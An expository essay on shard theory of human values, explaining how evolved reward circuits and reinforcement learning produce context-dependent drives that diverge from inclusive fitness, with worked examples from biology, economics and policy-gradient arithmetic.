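# Shard theory of human values: how drives can diverge from the evolutionary objectives that produced them

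## Natural selection, reward and learned values: the background

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how people acquire their values. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out with two collaborators in a series of essays in 2022. They propose that the genome supplies fairly simple circuits that issue reward, and that a person learns values over a lifetime under the influence of that reward, rather than having them written into the brain by the genome. The hypothesis adds to an older discussion in biology and psychology about why animals shaped by natural selection, including humans, often want things that do little or nothing to spread their genes.

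Anna, a hypothetical woman, likes sweet food, enjoys sex with her partner, uses contraception and has decided not to have children. An account of her behaviour has to distinguish between natural selection, reward and what she wants. Selection acted on the population of her ancestors, favouring inherited traits that led to more surviving offspring and kin. Reward is a process in her brain that occurs when she tastes sugar or has sex, whether or not she needs the calories or becomes pregnant. Her wants are her personal preferences, such as the almond cake from the bakery near her office, this partner and no other, a quiet house, and time to finish a book. People easily confuse the three because each can be given as the reason Anna eats cake.

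### Fitness, and two ways to explain a behaviour

Fitness in evolutionary biology concerns reproduction, not health. An animal can spread its genes by having offspring or by helping relatives, who carry copies of many of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness, often called inclusive genetic fitness, to account for both. *The inclusive fitness controversy*, a review of the debates over the idea, describes it as a weighted sum of the effects of an organism's behaviour on its own and others' reproductive success. The weights are coefficients of relatedness, which Hamilton set at one for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling and one-eighth for a cousin (quoted in Wild and West, 2026, *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*).

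The best-known result is Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a costly, helpful trait when

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, b the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, and r their relatedness. Suppose that having no children costs Anna two, and that she spends the time she saves on helping her sister. Her choice breaks even, in genetic terms, only if the sister raises four more children than she otherwise would have. So childlessness alone does not prove low inclusive fitness, though the bar for making up the loss is high.

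Wild and West also give a form that covers any trait:

W = w̄ + (β₀ + β₁r)Δz.

Here w̄ is average reproductive success in the population and Δz is how far the individual's trait departs from the average. β₀ is the effect of that departure on the individual's own success, and β₁ is its effect on a social partner's. For help that reduces the helper's own reproduction, β₀ is −c and β₁ is b, which recovers Hamilton's rule. If Anna's sister helps her more than is normal in the population, the resulting children count toward the sister's total and not Anna's, since otherwise the same child would be counted twice.

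Biologists still argue about this subtraction. Fromhage and colleagues have proposed a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the costs and benefits an individual receives from others. Wild and West reply that the supposed failures of Hamilton's measure rest on a misreading, and that the rival measure does not by itself predict which way selection will go. The dispute does not affect Anna's case, because both measures count offspring and neither contains a term for pleasure or preference.

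Both camps accept, in some form, that selection leads organisms to look *as if* someone had designed them to maximise their fitness. This appearance results from a long process of differential reproduction, not from a purpose in the organism's head. Biologists therefore distinguish proximate from evolutionary explanations, a separation that Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, traces to Ernst Mayr and the ethologist Niko Tinbergen. Proximate explanations describe a trait's mechanism and how it develops in the individual, while evolutionary explanations describe the trait's history in the lineage and how variations in it influenced fitness. The proximate explanation for Anna's sweet tooth covers the receptors on her tongue, the circuits behind them and the way her tastes formed in childhood. The evolutionary explanation is that sugar was scarce and worth finding for her ancestors.

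Mayr at first called the evolutionary kind of explanation "ultimate" and later recommended dropping the word. An evolutionary cause is not one of Anna's motives, but calling it "ultimate" may lead a reader to mistake it for her real motive, hidden beneath the one she would report.

### Organisms as executers of adaptations

The clearest statement of this point comes from evolutionary psychology, which tries to explain the mind by the problems our ancestors' minds had to solve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces the field's modern form to work in the late 1980s and early 1990s by the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologists John Tooby and Donald Symons. They use "adaptation" to mean an inherited feature that selection built up because it solved some problem affecting reproduction. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby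 and Cosmides wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers".

Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection constructed mechanisms over many generations, and that these mechanisms produce behaviour in response to the current environment. Nothing in this process checks the behaviour against its effect on fitness and corrects it, because selection cannot respond to an individual in a particular situation. Some of the mechanisms do work by seeking goals, but these are immediate goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers will ask how the salt increases her fitness. They would ask what salt-preference mechanism, if any, humans inherited, and how it fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it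 in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages.

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) opens by quoting two opponents of its view. Austin Hughes held that a biological explanation of widespread current behaviour must appeal to the behaviour's present contribution to inclusive fitness. Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social systems within a species could come from applying a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides answered that an organism's genes are fixed at conception, so nothing it meets later can have influenced the selection that produced them. Behaviour that still serves fitness does so because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism behind it. They accepted the fitness-maximiser as a modelling device, provided nobody took it literally.

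This answer seems right about causation, because today's consequences cannot explain a mechanism that existed before them. It leaves open how closely people's behaviour tracks fitness in practice, which has to be settled by counting descendants. A flexible enough set of mechanisms might track fitness well even in new surroundings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) brought the thesis to a wider public, particularly people who think about AI. His main example is the taste bud. It guided ancestral humans to sugar and fat when calories were scarce, and it responds the same way to ice cream, which holds more sugar, fat and salt than any food those ancestors met. Yudkowsky overstates the case when he says that nobody who deliberately aimed at fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving (one cookie does little harm to fitness, and sharing a plate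 of them may win allies). But he also notes, importantly for what came later, that a taste bud is a molecular sensor wired to reinforcement circuitry. It works by changing the organism's mind, so that the organism comes to want foods like the one it has just eaten. An adult's craving for chocolate therefore develops from the inherited sensor through learning, and the phrase "executing adaptations" does not explain how that learning works.

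### Reinforcement learning

The vocabulary used here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn what to do from a signal of success. The field took many of its early ideas from research on animal learning, and neuroscientists have since adopted some of its ideas. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the standard picture, in which an agent acts, its environment responds, and the cycle repeats. At each step, the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, which is followed by a new state and a number r, the reward.

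The agent's policy, written π(a|s), determines its behaviour by giving the probability of each possible action in each state. The learning process uses reward as a signal to change the policy, making actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations and actions that led to low reward less likely. In an animal, reward circuitry in the brain produces this signal.

Reward arrives moment by moment, and a good decision often pays off late. The value function deals with the delay. Starting from a given moment, the return is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones discounted:

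G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between zero and one. The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state if it follows its present policy. With γ at 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs seventeen. When Anna stands in the bakery queue no sugar has reached her tongue, so the reward from sugar is still zero, but the value of standing there is already high.

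Some agents also learn a world model, which represents the current state of the world and predicts what will follow from an action. The simplest kind gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and the action. An agent can use a world model to plan. For example, Anna can work out that the bakery is closed on Mondays without walking there to check.

The remaining problem is credit assignment, or deciding which earlier thoughts or actions a reward should strengthen. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) gives the example of someone going out for pizza with friends. The taste of the first bite triggers reward. Before that, the person thought the company would be fun, knew the shop was close, took out a wallet and raised the slice. Any of these might have helped bring about the reward, and credit assignment will make some of them more likely to recur.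 *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models in AI, explains that it is harder to tell which steps mattered when the chain of actions is longer and the reward rarer. A world model helps because the agent can simulate an action's consequences in advance, instead of waiting for a rare reward before assigning credit to earlier steps.

Two of these terms can cause confusion later. The "value" in "value function" is a forecast of reward, whereas Pope and Turner use a person's "values" to mean any influences on decisions that operate in some contexts and not in others. In ordinary English, a "reward" is something people want, and textbooks reinforce that impression when they describe the agent's goal as maximizing the sum of rewards. Researchers use that sum to rank policies. Whether an agent that has learned from reward also wants reward is a separate question, and Turner proposes replacing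 the word with "cognition-updater" to keep the question open.

### Shard theory and its two gaps

The essays that make up the theory appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where AI has long been a topic. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) collected them in a sequence, *Shard Theory*, which lists Charles Foster and Logan Smith as co-authors. Pope and Turner published the essay that gives the theory its name on 4 September 2022. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Their interest in people was partly practical, because humans are the only known general intelligences that develop human values, and anyone who hopes to give an AI system such values has reason to ask how humans get them.

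In shard theory, human values are contextual influences on choice that reward has built up during a person's life. A shard is a set of such influences that grew from similar past rewards and is most active in similar contexts. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates the person's reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. Afterwards, the friend's presence tends to draw the person into spending time together. Under this definition, love of a friend and the pull of a donut are both values. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, David Udell (2022) roughly maps the parts of reinforcement learning onto the brain, with the reward circuitry fixed by the genome and located beneath the cortex, and much of the learning system in the neocortex, the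 brain's outer layer. Udell called shard theory a research programme and judged that, given the usual odds, it would probably not succeed.

Three decades before shard theory was proposed in 2022, Tooby and Cosmides argued that drives diverge from fitness. Turner takes it as given that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise for it. Shard theory adds an account of how an adult's wants develop from inherited circuitry. Here Pope and Turner partly disagree with Tooby and Cosmides, who expected selection to have built many specialised mechanisms and were ready to count "protect your infant" among the goals those mechanisms contain. Pope and Turner doubt that genes can specify such a goal, because a brain has to learn the concept of "my infant" before anything can refer to it. They think the genome supplies cruder prompts and most of the content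 of a person's values comes from learning.

If shard theory is right, what people want can diverge from genetic fitness in two ways. The fitness-reward gap is the difference between what spreads genes and what the reward circuitry rewards. For example, the circuitry responds to sugar a person does not need and to sex that cannot lead to conception. The reward-value gap is the difference between what the circuitry rewards and what the person comes to want. Most people know that heroin would activate their reward circuitry more strongly than almost anything else in their lives, yet most do not want to take it.

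A biologist can find a gap between fitness and reward by comparing what triggers reward with what increases reproduction. A gap between reward and values is harder to establish, because a sceptic can explain nearly any sacrifice as the pursuit of a larger reward later.

Anna's decision not to have children could come from a gap between fitness and reward or from a gap between reward and her values. Perhaps her reward circuitry responds to sex, company and a baby's face, but not to the number of her descendants, and contraception lets her have the sex and company without the baby. The gap between fitness and reward would then be enough to explain her decision, and she may be getting as much reward as her life can offer. Or perhaps she expects that raising a child would be more rewarding than anything else she could do, but declines because she cares more about her work. In that case, what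 she wants differs from what would bring her the most reward, as well as from what would increase her fitness.

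## Why selection produces drives and not a desire for fitness

Both explanations of Anna's childlessness assume that her reward circuitry does not respond to the number of her descendants. A brain that issued reward only for surviving offspring and kin would have to learn everything else, and the evidence available to it would make that difficult. If it could learn this well, it would seem to have an advantage, because it would come to like sugar where sugar helped and stop liking it where it did not.

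### What one life can teach

Take an ancestor of Anna's who can feed her family on sweet fruit or on starchy roots. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that sweet food raises a child's chance of surviving from 50% to 51%. A statistician who wanted to detect that difference, with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

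children on each diet. The first bracket sets the two error rates, the second measures the noise in a yes-or-no outcome, and the denominator is the squared difference between the diets. Because of the square, an effect half as large needs four times as many children.

The ancestor has perhaps four children. If she raises two on each diet and then adopts whichever did better, tossing a coin when they tie, she picks the better diet 50.75% of the time. The result also arrives years after the meals, when many other things have happened to each child, so credit assignment can barely connect it to the diet. The taste of sugar, by contrast, follows the bite within a second and recurs thousands of times a year.

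A lineage accumulates the sample easily. If each generation includes 20,000 children of parents with an inherited sweet tooth and 20,000 of parents without one, two generations are enough. Nobody has to run the test, either. Carriers of the sweet tooth leave 51 survivors for every 50 left by the others, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 2% a generation. In the simplest genetic model, carriers who start at one in a thousand make up half the population after about 350 generations, or roughly 9,000 years. (A single new copy of the gene would usually disappear by bad luck before it got going. The standard approximation gives it about a 4% chance of spreading.)

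So a gene that helps build a reward for sweetness can outcompete a gene that helps build a reward for surviving children. Carriers of the first gene choose the better food from childhood, while carriers of the second choose almost at random.

A reward also needs something to respond to. A receptor on the tongue can bind a sugar molecule, but inclusive fitness depends partly on relatives the person has never met, and ancestral humans had no concept of a gene. Even in theory, inclusive fitness is hard to pursue. Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, show that it depends on who lives near whom and who shares which genes, and that events in earlier generations largely determine both. They conclude that individuals do not in general autonomously maximise their own inclusive fitness, though they will appear to when selection is weak. Selection could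 much more easily produce a desire for children, but that would be another drive toward something that usually goes along with fitness.

Suppose the effect is now reversed: sweet food becomes cheap and plentiful, and eating it lowers a child's chance of surviving from 50% to 49%. The food tastes the same to Anna. If she had children, she would learn as little from them about the new danger as her ancestor learned from theirs about the old benefit. Sugar still triggers reward, and the reward still strengthens whatever led to the sugar.

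More experience does not help Anna either. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats innate reward signals as evidence about a quantity the mind is trying to estimate. Learning arrives at the right answer if the signal is correct on average, however noisy it is, but can fail if the signal is systematically wrong. The paper's example of failure is a learner whose target is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar. Anna may read a nutrition study of tens of thousands of people, which gives her evidence from a much larger sample than her own experience. The study would change what she believes about the almond cake and might change whether she buys it, but the cake would taste as good as before.

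### Economists on why people enjoy food

The same problem arises in economics. Economists describe choice with a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the agent picks the one with the highest number. They usually take this function as given, but Arthur Robson asked where it came from, and why it should include food and sex when these matter biologically only for the offspring they help produce.

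Robson's answer, in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), uses a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers whose payouts the player does not know. Each pull yields a rate of consumption, which in turn produces offspring at some rate. The levers stand for local conditions, such as which valley has game this year, which change too fast for any inherited instruction to specify the better lever. The relationship between food and offspring stays much the same for thousands of generations, so selection can fit a utility function to it. An individual who inherits that function needs only a simple rule of thumb to adapt to whatever levers turn up. The companion article, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001), adds the converse, that any rule that is optimal for all possible levers must behave as if it contained that precise function.

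*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) illustrates the advantage of an inherited preference with a small example. Option A yields one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B has these odds reversed. A learner tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more children, or tosses a coin if they tie. She ends up with B a third of the time, even though A yields 25% more children on average, a far larger difference than the one between fruit and roots. Someone born preferring A always chooses it and averages 1.67 children to the learner's 1.56, so her type doubles relative to the learners about every ten generations.

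Robson and Robalino compare selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to a manager. The owner knows how things turn out in the long run, but the manager knows today's conditions, so the owner sets the manager's incentives and delegates the choice. Nature has no owner, and the comparison only summarises the result of much trial and error, but it explains why that result is a set of drives and not a list of fixed responses. Robson's other reason is that drives need fewer specifications. A brain with an inherited response to every pair of a hundred foods would need 4,950 specifications, while a brain that ranks the foods needs only a hundred utilities and a way to compare two numbers.

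Small samples are not the only reason for drives. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) begin *Information, evolution and utility* by conceding that, for an agent who fully understands the causal and statistical structure of the world, the utility function "maximise the expected number of your descendants" does strictly better than one that puts any weight on eating or sex. This makes drives puzzling, and it implies that they help only when the agent misunderstands that structure.

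In their model an agent decides whether to accept an option, such as eating something that is risky to get. Accepting leads to reproductive success with probability p and rejecting with probability q. The agent sees imperfect signs of both and forms an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. Success gives her a utility of 1, failure 0, and the act of eating a further utility y, so she eats whenever y + δ > 0. Selection adjusts y, and the best value satisfies

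E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

The condition is that when the agent is exactly torn between the options, they should really be equally good on average. If she reads the signs correctly, y is zero, and she takes no pleasure in eating and eats only because she knows that food leads to survival and children. If she is systematically wrong when torn, y makes up for the error.

In one of their examples, rejecting always succeeds with probability 1/3, but the agent's estimate of that probability is random, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Accepting succeeds with a probability that is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and she knows it exactly. When the two options look equal to her, accepting is better by 1/6 on average. The best bonus for accepting, felt as pleasure, is 1/3. With it she succeeds about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% without it and 55.6% if she knew the true probability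 for rejecting. The pleasure recovers a little under half of the success she loses by not knowing that probability.

The strength of a drive therefore need not match the importance of what it leads to. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship. But when people have almost no reliable information against an action, the drive to take it becomes nearly impossible to override. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which is partly voluntary, though nobody can put it off for more than a few seconds.

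They argue that selection supplied drives rather than knowledge because drives are much easier to find by trial and error. A mutation can easily make a person like carrots a little more, and if carrots help, however complicated the reason, the liking spreads. Building in the facts about vitamin A and its effects on the body would require searching a vastly larger space of possibilities. They note that a couple of dozen pages can describe basic grammar, of which humans may have some inborn knowledge, while a summary of what is now known about nutrition would run to thousands.

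The agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model still gets utility from success itself, and they point out that removing this utility would be strictly harmful. They therefore explain why drives would appear *alongside* a desire for descendants, but they do not show that the desire would be missing. The case for its absence or weakness rests on the earlier points that offspring are too few and come too late to learn from, and that a simple circuit has nothing to detect. Vromen (2003), in *Why the economic conception of human behaviour might lack a biological basis*, objected more broadly that Robson's scenarios ignore distinctions which other evolutionary theorists had already drawn, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different once these distinctions are taken seriously.

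### Rewards that move with expectations

The same amount of fruit does not always feel equally good, even if reward stands in for a stable biological benefit. Rayo and Becker (2007) give a reason in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, which treats happiness as a measuring instrument with two defects. First, it has a floor and a ceiling, because a finite brain can produce only so much reward. Second, the agent cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some threshold ε.

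Suppose, again with invented numbers, that happiness runs from 0 to 1, that ε is 0.02, and that one grove yields an average of 50 fruit a day and another 51, with day-to-day variation of about 5. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 200 fruit, the groves differ by only 0.005 in average happiness, and the forager cannot tell them apart. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 50.5 fruit, the better grove makes her happy on 54% of days and the worse one on 46%, a difference of 0.08, which she can notice. Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump of this kind is the best possible design under their assumptions.

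A jump at 50.5 is useless in a rich season when every grove yields 150, because she is then happy whatever she does. The best position for the jump depends on how much she can expect to collect given everything she knows, including her own past harvests and her neighbours'. Habituation and envy both follow from the model, and her happiness keeps returning to its long-run average however well she does. This widens the gap between fitness and reward even when the environment hasn't changed. On this account, reward in the ancestral world would have tracked doing better than expected, and a family that ate well for a decade would not have been happier for it.

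### Searching for the best reward function

The economists derived their results on paper. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who work on reinforcement learning, simulated the problem. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separate the fitness measure by which a designer scores an agent's whole life from the reward function by which the agent learns during that life. The optimal reward function is

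r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], where h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩ and E ∼ P.

R is the set of reward functions that the agent A could have. The agent spends its life learning from one of them, r, in an environment E drawn at random from a distribution P. This produces a history h, which the function F scores. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score. R includes a reward for fitness itself, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that one. Whether it does better depends on the agent and the environments.

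In Singh and colleagues' first simulation, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one on each step when it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst, and the ideal penalty was small. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 when it was thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. Some other reward functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent spent its time drinking and ate too little. Thirst is a drive in the sense used here because it concerns something with no fitness value of its own. It helps because the agent does not have to learn from missed meals that water matters.

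In a later experiment, reported in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues put an agent among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears in one of the other two corridors, and the agent can see it only when it gets there. The agent plans with a world model built on the false assumption that the agent's current observation contains everything it needs to know, so the model predicts food where the agent found food before. The average number of worms eaten over 10,000 steps was as follows.

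| What the agent is rewarded for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only (the fitness measure) | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it acts at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly for doing what it has not done lately, and a little for eating | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded for exactly what the designers scored did far worse than one that moved at random. It got stuck because it planned for the right objective with a bad model. The best reward weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, and something like curiosity kept the agent searching corridors that it had no reason to visit based on its model.

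Neither simulation contains a population, genes or mutation. The researchers chose which features a reward could depend on, then used a computer to search through reward functions in tiny worlds. Singh and colleagues also say that proxies would lose their advantage in simple cases where the environment is stable and the learner has enough time and can reach the best policy. A simple reward for fitness would then be enough. Proxies work better for agents with short lives and poor models. This restriction does little to weaken the argument for animals, since they all fit that description.

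David Ackley and Michael Littman had built a simulation closer to evolution in 1991. Each simulated creature inherited two neural networks. An evaluation network, fixed for life, scored how good the present situation was, and an action network changed during life to bring about situations with higher scores. Creatures reproduced and passed on both networks with mutations. Populations that combined evolution with learning lasted longer than populations with only one of them. Ackley and Littman did not specify which situations the evaluation networks should score highly, but lineages with poor evaluation networks died out.

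### When a proxy fails, and when selection repairs it

Sweetness is a proxy for nourishment, and nourishment is a proxy for surviving children. Proxies fail in many fields, and in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that these failures share one mechanism. Their opening example is a school that teaches to the test once test scores become its target. They argue that whenever someone rewards or selects on the basis of an imperfect measure, a pressure arises that tends to make the measure a worse guide to the goal. Often the measure fails only partly.

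The reversed sugar example involved no such pressure, because the world simply changed while the drive stayed the same. Pressure adds a second way to fail, and for Anna it comes from two sources. Her own learning is a search for whatever triggers reward, so if sweets are easier to get than fruit, she will find that out. Bakers and food companies also compete for customers who choose by taste, and they can make a recipe sweeter without making it more nourishing. Ancestral foragers eating wild fruit had fewer chances to get sweetness without nourishment.

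Several commentators on the article thought its theory too sweeping. One objection was that people use proxies in everyday rules of thumb without making them less reliable, because in those cases the interests on both sides are aligned. A dark cloud, for instance, remains a good sign of rain however many people act on it, since nobody gains by making false clouds. Another objection was that two of the article's biological cases, runaway sexual selection and competition among newborn marsupials, are not failures, and that the theory should give more weight to how hard signals are to produce. If a signal is hard to produce, faking it may bring no net benefit. Both objections seem right, and they narrow the theory usefully. A proxy degrades under pressure when a person or learning process gains by raising it and can do that more easily than serve the goal.

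Selection can repair a drive that has gone wrong only if people differ in the drive for genetic reasons and the harm reduces the number of children or other kin who survive. A craving that kills people at seventy has little effect on how many descendants they leave. The repair is also slow. If one person in a thousand lacks the sweet tooth when sugar turns harmful, the 2% disadvantage in the example needs about 340 generations to bring the others down to half the population. Even a 20% disadvantage would need about 31 generations, or nearly eight centuries, and factory-made sweets have existed for fewer than ten generations. Before selection catches up, the food may have changed again. John and colleagues use the term "proxy treadmill" for this kind of race, in which each correction of the proxy meets a new way of exploiting it.

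Selection can also preserve a drive that everyone would be better off without. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes a population in which selfish individuals always out-reproduce their more generous neighbours. Selfishness spreads, everyone's social surroundings get worse, and average fitness falls from one generation to the next. A drive survives as long as its carriers have higher fitness than those around them, even if everyone's fitness is lower than in earlier generations.

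## How reward produces context-dependent drives

Natural selection can give Anna a tongue that detects sugar and a circuit that produces reward when it does, but not a liking for the almond cake from the bakery near her office, because none of her ancestors ever encountered that cake. Pope and Turner try to explain how such a circuit leads a person to like a particular cake, using a few assumptions about the brain and a claim about what reward does.

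### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that genes determine the large-scale layout of the cortex, such as where the optic nerve ends, but that in most of the cortex the fine connections between neighbouring neurons start out random. If so, a newborn's cortex has no circuit for "juice" or "mother", and learning has to build one. Experiments on ferrets fit this picture. When surgeons redirected nerves from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part developed much of the organisation of a visual area. The experiments concern perception, though, and some motivations do seem to be inborn.

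Shard theory also assumes that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction. The brain predicts what the senses will register next, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Because the actual sensory input serves as the right answer, this learning needs no teacher or reward. Over months, it produces a world model. A baby who can predict where a toy train will come out of a tunnel must have some pattern of brain activity that stands for the train while it is out of sight. CHAI names predictive processing, a family of theories that treat the brain as a predictor of its own inputs, as one of shard theory's starting points.

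The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning and that inherited circuits supply the reward. Pope and Turner leave open which reinforcement-learning algorithm the brain uses. That was prudent, but it causes a problem later because some algorithms are more likely than others to produce a learner that pursues reward.

Shard theory's safer assumptions are that the brain learns by prediction and by reinforcement. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report general agreement that prediction errors drive learning, despite much controversy about how the brain computes them. They also recount work by Edward Tolman and others, who showed that animals learn associations between neutral things without any reinforcement and use them later. Learning from reward alone could not explain this "latent" learning, but we would expect it in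 a brain that also learns by prediction.

### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. They offer it as detailed speculation about how a simple value might form.

At first, a baby has little more than reflexes. Her hand closes on whatever touches her palm, and she sucks whatever touches her lips. One day she grasps a juice pouch and sucks on it, and the sugar on her tongue activates her reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens whatever in her brain led to the sip. Because her brain has learned little so far, the result is a crude rule that moves her hand toward the pouch's bright shape when it is in the middle of her visual field.

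Meanwhile, she is building a world model by learning to predict, and eventually the model includes pouches she cannot see. She turns around, finds the pouch behind her and drinks. The reward strengthens turning around in the context "pouch behind me". That context is a state of her world model, because she cannot see the pouch before she turns. Her belief about where the juice is can now influence what she does. This explains how a circuit that responds only to sugar can produce an interest in an object in the world.

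Later she learns chains of actions, such as crawling to the kitchen, pointing at the fridge and waiting for her father. The sugar comes only at the end, but repeated success strengthens the earlier steps too. A good world model lets her combine familiar steps in a new order when the pouch is somewhere new. By now, some of her juice shard's influences are hardly more than reflexes, while others depend on her predictions about where a plan will lead.

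The baby has other shards too, perhaps including one that formed around being close to her mother. If her mother is in the living room and the juice is in the kitchen, the shards influence where she crawls through a process Pope and Turner call "bidding". When the juice shard is active, it makes plans more likely if her world model predicts that they lead to juice, and perhaps makes other plans less likely. Pope and Turner think most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a thermostat is. A baby who keeps turning back and forth between the kitchen and her mother reaches neither, and the slight unpleasantness of this should weaken the dithering, so that her plans become more coherent over time.

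Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who condensed the theory into nine theses, gives an example in which the bid works through attention. If remembering juice has tended to produce plans that end in juice, reinforcement will make the memory come up at useful moments. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024), which compares those theses with psychology and neuroscience, doubts that the reward system can control what a person is conscious of. It accepts the simpler parts of the account, which resemble the conditioning that Pavlov found in dogs and Skinner in rats. Its larger objection is that people probably get most of the concepts behind their long-term plans from imitation and from what others tell them.

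Pope and Turner acknowledge that their essay leaves out imitation and culture. This gap matters less when Anna wants juice, because having tasted it is enough to explain why she wants it. But if she wants to finish a book because her grandmother admired people who read, a defender of the theory has to show which rewards were involved, and it is easy to invent some after the fact.

### One rewarded reach, in numbers

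A small calculation shows how reward can produce a drive tied to a context. It uses a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly. The simplest version, called REINFORCE, changes the learner's adjustable weights θ by

Δθ = α r ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is the learning rate and r the reward. The last term is the direction in which the weights have to move to make the action just taken, a, more probable in the situation s.

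Give Anna two possible actions, reaching and looking away. Each has a score, h, and the scores determine the probabilities:

π(reach) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h_reach − h_away)).

The situation's four features are a pouch, a high chair, the kitchen and her father, each with a strength x of ½. An action's score is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight for that action. All the weights start at zero, so the scores are equal and she reaches half the time.

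For these scores, the policy gradient changes the weight that connects feature i to action k by

Δθ = α r (1ₖ − π(k|s)) xᵢ,

where 1ₖ is one for the action she took and zero for the other. Suppose she reaches and gets juice, with r = 1 and α = 1. The bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for reaching and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for looking away. Each of the four weights for reaching therefore rises by 0.5 × ½ = 0.25, and each weight for looking away falls by as much. When the same situation comes round again, reaching scores 4 × ½ × 0.25 = 0.5 and looking away scores −0.5. The gap is 1, which gives a 73% chance of reaching. In other situations, also with four features of strength ½, the same weights give different results.

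| Situation | Features shared with the rewarded one | Gap between the scores | Chance of reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouch, high chair, kitchen, father | 4 of 4 | 1 | 73% |
| Pouch and father, but outdoors in the pram | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 62% |
| A toy in the bath, with her mother | 0 of 4 | 0 | 50% |

One sip has made her more likely to reach in the kitchen, somewhat more likely to reach in the pram, and no more likely to reach in the bath. A second rewarded reach in the kitchen would raise her probability of reaching there from 73% to 82%, and a third would raise it to 87%. The increases get smaller because the bracket shrinks as reaching becomes more likely.

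Suppose that her father starts handing her empty pouches. With r at zero, the update is zero whatever she does, so she keeps reaching 73% of the time for as long as the pouches are empty. Her tendency to reach doesn't include a prediction of juice that an empty pouch could prove wrong. Leon Lang (2023) points out in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* that, with some algorithms, an artificial agent's policy also stops changing when its reward function is replaced with one that rewards nothing.

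Most practical versions of the method subtract a baseline, b, which stands for the reward the learner expected:

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a|s).

If Anna has come to expect juice whenever she reaches, b is 1 after a reach and an empty pouch counts as a loss of 1. A single disappointment then lowers her chance of reaching from 73% to 61%. As she stops expecting juice, further disappointments count for less. The expectation has to be specific to reaching. If she were equally disappointed whatever she did, the losses from reaching and from looking away would cancel on average, and she would have no steady tendency to stop reaching.

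Lang extends this kind of arithmetic to bids. Suppose that each active shard adds to the log-probabilities of the possible actions, and a formula like the one above converts the total into a choice. If juice contributes a gap of 1 in favour of reaching and wariness of the dog beside the pouch contributes 1.5 against, the total is −0.5 and Anna reaches 38% of the time. Lang does not know whether brains or trained networks work this way and recommends looking inside policy networks to find out.

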